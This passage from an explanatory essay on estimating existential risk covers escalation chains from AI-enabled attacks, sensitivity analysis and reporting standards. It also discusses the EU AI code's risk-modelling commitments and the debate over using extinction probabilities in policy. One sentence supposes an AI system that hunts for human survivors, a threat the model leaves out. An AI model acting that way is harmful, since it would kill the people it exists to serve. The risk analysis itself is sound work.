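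Existing lists of estimates aren't built this way. Aird (2020) collected published figures in a database that puts unconditional and conditional estimates on separate sheets, and warned that it is often hard to tell exactly what an estimator meant. The definition matters a lot for climate change, for example. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from climate change by 2120 at about 0.1%, but guesses that total risk would fall by 0.1 to 1 percentage points if climate change stopped being an issue. The second figure includes effects on other risks, such as lower international tension, so it is the figure to compare with the cost of a climate policy. Adding it to a table of direct risks would count some extinctions twice.

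### Choosing which step to work on

Halving any step of a pure product halves the result, as with the three layers of defence that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed. EA Forum's *Defense in depth* adds that the absolute size of the step makes no difference. Cutting a 50% step to 25% does as much good as cutting a 2% step to 1%. The multiplication therefore can't show which step to work on. That depends on what each improvement costs, whether anyone knows how to achieve it, and how many other routes pass through the same step.

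The opening chain had chances of 10% for the attack, 5% for war, 20% for a nuclear exchange and 2% for extinction. In the same invented decade, wars also broke out in 1% of the versions without an attack, and 10% of those wars turned nuclear. We give these exchanges the same 2% chance of extinction, and assume for simplicity that the attack is the whole reason for the difference between the two groups. Ten million versions then include 380 extinctions, 200 after an attack and 180 without one.

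| Step halved | Extinctions left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 290 | 24% |
| War after an attack | 280 | 26% |
| Nuclear use in any great-power war | 190 | 50% |
| Nobody survives an exchange | 190 | 50% |

Halving the attacks removes fewer than 100 extinctions because the worlds that avoid an attack can still have an ordinary war. Halving either of the last two steps removes more because both routes pass through them. Whatever numbers replace the invented ones, halving the last step removes at least as many extinctions as halving an earlier one, as long as every route in the model ends with survivors of a nuclear exchange.

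Food reserves may still be the wrong choice, because they would do little against an AI system that hunts for survivors, a threat this model leaves out. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that blocking an essential step can lower the risk from that route, but that claims about total risk must also account for alternative routes and shared weaknesses. Attackers might also switch targets if one became hard to hit.

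Shared causes are often the best targets for intervention. In the example of tense and calm worlds, total extinction risk is about 1.33%. Preventing every attack lowers it to 1.25%, while reducing the share of tense worlds from 30% to 15% lowers it to 0.93%. The second reduction is about five times as large because tension raises the risk whether or not an attack happens. However, nobody knows how to halve international tension, so a modest programme that works may be more useful than an attempt to do so.

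Percentage reductions from different programmes can't be added together. If two organisations each halve the probability of a different step, the product falls by 75%, but their separate claims of a 50% cut add up to 100%.

### Which number drives the answer

A sensitivity analysis changes the inputs to find out which affect the answer most. The simplest version changes one input at a time. The table does this for the opening chain, whose total is 20 in a million, using invented ranges.

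| Step | Estimate | Range | Total per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 10% | 5% to 20% | 10 to 40 |
| War after the attack | 5% | 1% to 30% | 4 to 120 |
| Nuclear exchange | 20% | 10% to 40% | 10 to 40 |
| Nobody survives | 2% | 0.5% to 10% | 5 to 100 |

The probability that an attack leads to war adds the most uncertainty to the total. Its range covers a factor of 30, and because the model only multiplies probabilities together, the total varies by the same factor. Research is therefore most useful on this step, even though halving the probability of any step would lower the total equally.

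If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, the analyst can estimate each step's share of the spread. A step's variance on the log scale is proportional to the square of the logarithm of the ratio between the top and bottom of its range. These squares are 1.9 for the attack, 11.6 for war, 1.9 for the exchange and 9.0 for survival, so war accounts for about 47% of the spread and survival for 37%. The range of the total spans a factor of about 140. If better evidence narrowed the war step to between 3% and 10%, that factor would fall to 44. Perfect knowledge of how often attacks happen would only reduce it to about 115.

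Changing one input at a time misses errors that affect several steps. An analyst who has underestimated how aggressively leaders behave under pressure has probably also underestimated the probabilities of both war and nuclear use. Setting both probabilities to the top of their ranges gives 240 in a million, twice the highest figure in the table.

### When prevention makes the remaining disasters worse

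A prevention programme usually stops the disasters that are easiest to prevent. Better security might defeat small criminal groups but not the cyber units of a large state, so the attacks that still succeeded would be more dangerous on average. In the earlier example of mild and severe catastrophes, preventing all the mild ones raised P(E|C) even though it lowered the joint risk of catastrophe and extinction, so a funder who judged the programme by P(E|C) would have wrongly considered it a failure.

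The mistake can also make a bad policy look good. Suppose again that a mild catastrophe and a severe one each have a 5% chance, and that a careless rule change raises the chance of a mild one to 15%. P(E|C) falls from 5% to 3%, but the joint risk rises from 0.5% to 0.6%. Anyone who tracks P(E|C) from year to year should therefore also report P(C) and the joint risk.

### What a usable report contains

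*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of risk from Kaplan and Garrick, two pioneers of reactor risk analysis. It has three parts: a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The paper argues that a probability without a scenario gives an incomplete picture, and that a scenario without a probability can't support a decision about trade-offs. It also says that published estimates tend to overlook dependencies between events. A report on an escalation model that met these standards would describe each scenario, give its likelihood and consequences, and account for dependencies between events.

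| Item | What it might say for the opening chain |
|---|---|
| Definitions | An AI-enabled attack that cripples a nuclear-armed state, within ten years; no living humans within thirty |
| The tree | Every branch and exit, with a reason beside each arrow |
| Source of each number | War after the attack: a published war rate multiplied by the analyst's own guess at the effect of an attack |
| Ranges | A 90% range for each step, and the mean, median and 90% range of the total |
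| Shared causes | Tension is the first branch; two steps rely on the same Cold War records and share a draw |
| Remainder | 40% of extinctions after the catastrophe would follow routes that aren't in the tree |
| Step that drives the answer | War after the attack, with about half of the spread |

Analysts are most tempted to skimp on the source column. "Expert judgement" is too vague, because a reader needs to know whether an expert estimated this exact step or the analyst borrowed a figure for something similar. Assumptions can also go out of date. For example, a probability that depends on two governments having a working hotline needs revising when the hotline closes, but a reader can only tell that it needs revising if the report mentions the hotline.

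A report that gives both the conditional probability and the causal effect should list them on separate lines and name the shared causes the analyst adjusted for.

### What developers have agreed to under the EU code

AI companies have some obligations of this kind in Europe. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chapter's chairs say they drafted it assuming it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

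Companies that sign agree to do the following for each systemic risk they identify:

1. Write scenarios, in an appropriate number and level of detail.
2. Model the risk with methods that are at least "state of the art", building on those scenarios.
3. Estimate the probability and severity of harm.
4. Compare the result with criteria set in advance, allowing a safety margin for uncertainty, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

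Companies also send a report to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market. It includes the results of the modelling, the estimates, the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model, and the conditions under which the company's case for proceeding would no longer hold. Companies also compare the risk with their safeguards in place against the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. This comparison comes close to answering the causal question a policymaker cares about, how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

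The code allows an estimate to be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate". The criteria must include tiers of model capability but need not include risk estimates. Touzet and colleagues object to relying on capability scores alone, since a score is an input to a risk model and doesn't measure harm. Jackson and colleagues note that the code doesn't define "state of the art" and that experts have reached no consensus on it. A company could therefore comply without building anything like an escalation tree or following a scenario as far as war or extinction.

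### The case against point estimates in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. They say governments have to justify burdensome measures, such as restricting the release of open AI models, to the people those measures will burden, and that a forecaster's opinion is a poor justification. They don't object to forecasting as research.

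They consider three ways to support a probability. The first is to count similar events, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to reason from a theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones, but no comparable theory covers AI development and how governments will manage it. The third is personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The upper quartile for superforecasters was 1%, and their lower quartile was too close to zero to read off the graph.

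titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, makes a similar point about data. A trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current technology, and the worry is about future systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records don't settle the matter because scoring rules barely penalise people who overestimate rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, showing that the first is better would take on the order of 100 million forecasts under one common rule and a trillion under another. These numbers depend heavily on the set-up. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a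 true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand forecasts would be enough under the first rule. Such a test is feasible for rare events in general, but it wouldn't show that the winner's skill extended to human extinction, and this is the stronger part of their objection.

They also worry about false precision. Experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then interpret just as vaguely. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

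*a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, defends probabilities as a complement to scenarios and as a way to hold people accountable for their predictions. The accountability argument works best for forecasts of AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor already accept. A commenter on their essay raised a stronger objection. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter replied that, with so much uncertainty, policies should also help if the risk is high.

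Both sides could agree to work out how large the risk must be for a policy to be worthwhile. Suppose a $500 million programme would cut the risk of extinction this decade by a tenth, and value each of the 8 billion people alive at $1 million. The programme breaks even if the risk is about one in 1.6 million, or 0.00006%. The four-step chain's 90% range, 0.001% to 0.11%, lies entirely above that, so the programme is worthwhile at any estimate in the range. Suppose instead that halting some kind of AI development would cost $5 trillion and halve the risk. That breaks even at a risk of 0.125%, just above the top of the range, so the decision depends on the exact estimate, which critics distrust.

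The tenth and the half are also guesses, which weakens the calculation. With 8 billion lives at stake, almost any cheap programme passes, including a useless one whose advocates claim a small effect. The evidence that a programme works therefore deserves more scrutiny than the estimate of total risk. For a hotline, that might mean checking whether leaders used it in past crises and whether it would keep working after a cyberattack.
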